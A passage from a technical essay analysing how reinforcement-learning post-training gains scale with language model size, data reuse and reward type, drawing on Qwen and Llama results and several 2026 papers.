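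Doubling the data multiplies the loss by 2^(−k). The table below applies this to the fitted values and the published final losses. The last column estimates how much each model gained from the second half of its training data.

| Base model | Slope k | Errors removed per doubling | Problems solved after training | Points from last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.006 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 0.4 |
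| 3 billion | 0.028 | 1.9% | 14.2% | 1.7 |
| 7 billion | 0.051 | 3.5% | 28.5% | 2.6 |
| 14 billion | 0.074 | 5.0% | 39.5% | 3.2 |
| 32 billion | 0.099 | 6.7% | 50.6% | 3.5 |
| 72 billion | 0.116 | 7.8% | 56.4% | 3.7 |

Larger models gain more points from each doubling and eliminate a larger share of their errors. Most supervised fine-tuning results show the opposite. Nearly all of the growth in points gained per doubling occurs below 32 billion parameters.

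The same values give a rough exchange rate between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The smaller model finished with a loss of 0.715 and the larger one with 0.494. On the larger model's fitted line, its loss was 0.715 when it had seen

(0.715/0.494)^(1/0.099) ≈ 40

times less data, or roughly 1,300 problems. For the smaller model to reach 0.494, it would need about 1,400 times more data than it had. Per doubling of model size, that is a saving of between 5 and 6 times at the easier target and about 27 times at the harder one.

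Both figures are imprecise. The factor of 1,400 is far beyond anything tested, and the real curves are flatter at the start of training than the straight line implies. Tan and colleagues also sorted the problems from easiest to hardest and measured progress during a single run, so a model that had seen 1,300 problems had seen only the easiest ones.

An alternative formula in the paper's appendix separates the size of a model's possible improvement from its speed. When the formula is fitted to the first 30% of training, the total possible reduction in loss rises from 0.07 at 3 billion parameters to 0.33 at 32 billion, then falls slightly to 0.31 at 72 billion. The number of problems needed for half of that reduction has no clear trend, at about 5,100 for 3 billion parameters, 3,600 for 32 billion and 5,900 for 72 billion. This suggests that larger models learn more from the same problems but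 do not approach their limit any sooner, which is hard to reconcile with a simple selection account.

Tan and colleagues tested the main law by fitting it to models of up to 32 billion parameters and predicting the slope for 72 billion. They report close agreement. The predicted slope works out to 0.132, somewhat steeper than the 0.116 from the fit that included the largest model, so the leveling off may be slightly stronger than it appeared from the smaller models. The law has no formula for E(N), so the test covers only how fast the 72-billion-parameter model improves, not how well it performs. The slope also rises less regularly with model size than the formula implies. In an earlier version of the paper, the slopes fitted separately to each base model fell from 0.027 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.018 at 3 billion.

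Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters followed the same kind of curve but with lower slopes. Each doubling of the data removed about 5% of errors for the instruction-tuned Llama 70B and 7% for the instruction-tuned Qwen 72B. Size alone therefore does not determine how much a model learns from checked answers.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) provides stronger evidence for this. It compares models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, pretrained on the same 50 billion tokens. The larger base model was better at mathematics, but reinforcement learning improved it barely more than it improved the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain from reinforcement learning. The Qwen slopes may therefore partly reflect how much mathematics the larger models learned in pretraining. *Understanding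 Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* fits a law for how the post-training learning curve changes with pretraining compute, which combines model size and pretraining length.

### Reusing problems

The number of different problems matters less than the law seems to imply. Tan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models for a fixed number of steps on smaller and smaller sets of problems, repeating each problem more often to make up the difference. Using each problem up to 25 times did not significantly change the final loss, but at 100 repetitions the models began to overfit.

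A full run had about 100 steps of 512 problems, so about 2,000 problems used 25 times each worked about as well as 50,000 used once. D in the scaling law is therefore closer to a measure of training time than of how much data someone has to collect. The same is true of the exchange rates above. The reuse experiment covered only one model size. A larger model might need fewer distinct problems, or it might memorize them sooner and tolerate less repetition.

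### Why the two kinds of reward may differ

A learned reward contains only as much information as its comparisons. In the selection model of Aouad and colleagues, the limit on improvement also depends on how far the policy moves from its starting point. The full limit is

s√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence and, as before, s is the spread in answer quality, M the number of comparisons and p the share of answers relevant to a new prompt. With 10,000 comparisons and p at 0.01, the limit stops rising once K reaches about 5.3. Doubling the comparisons extends that distance by only 0.7.

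Policy size does not appear in the formula, but it could affect s. If a larger policy's answers are more consistently good, there is less to gain from choosing among them. The larger policy would then improve less at every distance but run out of useful information at the same distance as a smaller one. This matches the pattern Gao and colleagues observed. Comparing the spread of grades among each policy's answers before training would test this explanation.

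A checked answer is not limited by comparisons, but it teaches nothing when every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong, because none of them beats the average. If a policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt (a different p from the one above), a group of G answers contains both kinds with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

A group of eight answers contains both successes and failures 34% of the time for a policy that succeeds on 5% of attempts, and 94% of the time for one that succeeds on 30%. The stronger policy therefore learns from nearly three times as many problems. At a success rate of 95%, the share of mixed groups falls back to 34%, so gains should eventually shrink as models master the training problems. A learned reward model almost never gives two answers the same score, so even a weak policy gets some signal from every group, though much of it may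 be noise.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) directly tested the effect of the starting success rate. With sparse rewards, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that initially showed the target behavior 3.9% of the time failed to learn it, while a version that started at 26.6% succeeded. With denser rewards, both ended above 85%. These results are close to what the coverage theory predicts, and they concern the starting policy's behavior more than its size.

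The two sets of results may also conflict less than they appear to. The smallest policy Hou and colleagues trained had 9 billion parameters, while most of the rise that Tan and colleagues found was below 32 billion. The subject alone cannot explain why the larger policies gained less in Hou and colleagues' study, because they trained on mathematics too, using a reward model trained on correctness labels. Training the same policies on the same problems with both kinds of reward would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the size range.

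### From mathematics to assistant behavior

The mathematics results apply most directly to requests whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that passes a test or keeping to a word limit. Most of what people want from an assistant, including tact, clear explanation and sensible refusals, still depends on human judgment or a model of it. The experiments with learned rewards are a better guide to those qualities, and they give less reason to expect a large policy to gain more than a small one from additional data.

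Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests, from school problems to competitions, but led to very little improvement in programming or science. On logic puzzles, some of the larger models got worse as training continued. A large model's steep slope in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to training on conversation.

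There is also less reason to expect one scaling law to hold everywhere in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games. Their fitted laws predicted performance well with up to 100 times more compute, but in one game the best model size for a given amount of compute did not rise steadily. They argue against assuming that scaling laws exist for every task. Their agents were small networks, not language models, but assistant training also combines many skills that a model may learn at different times.
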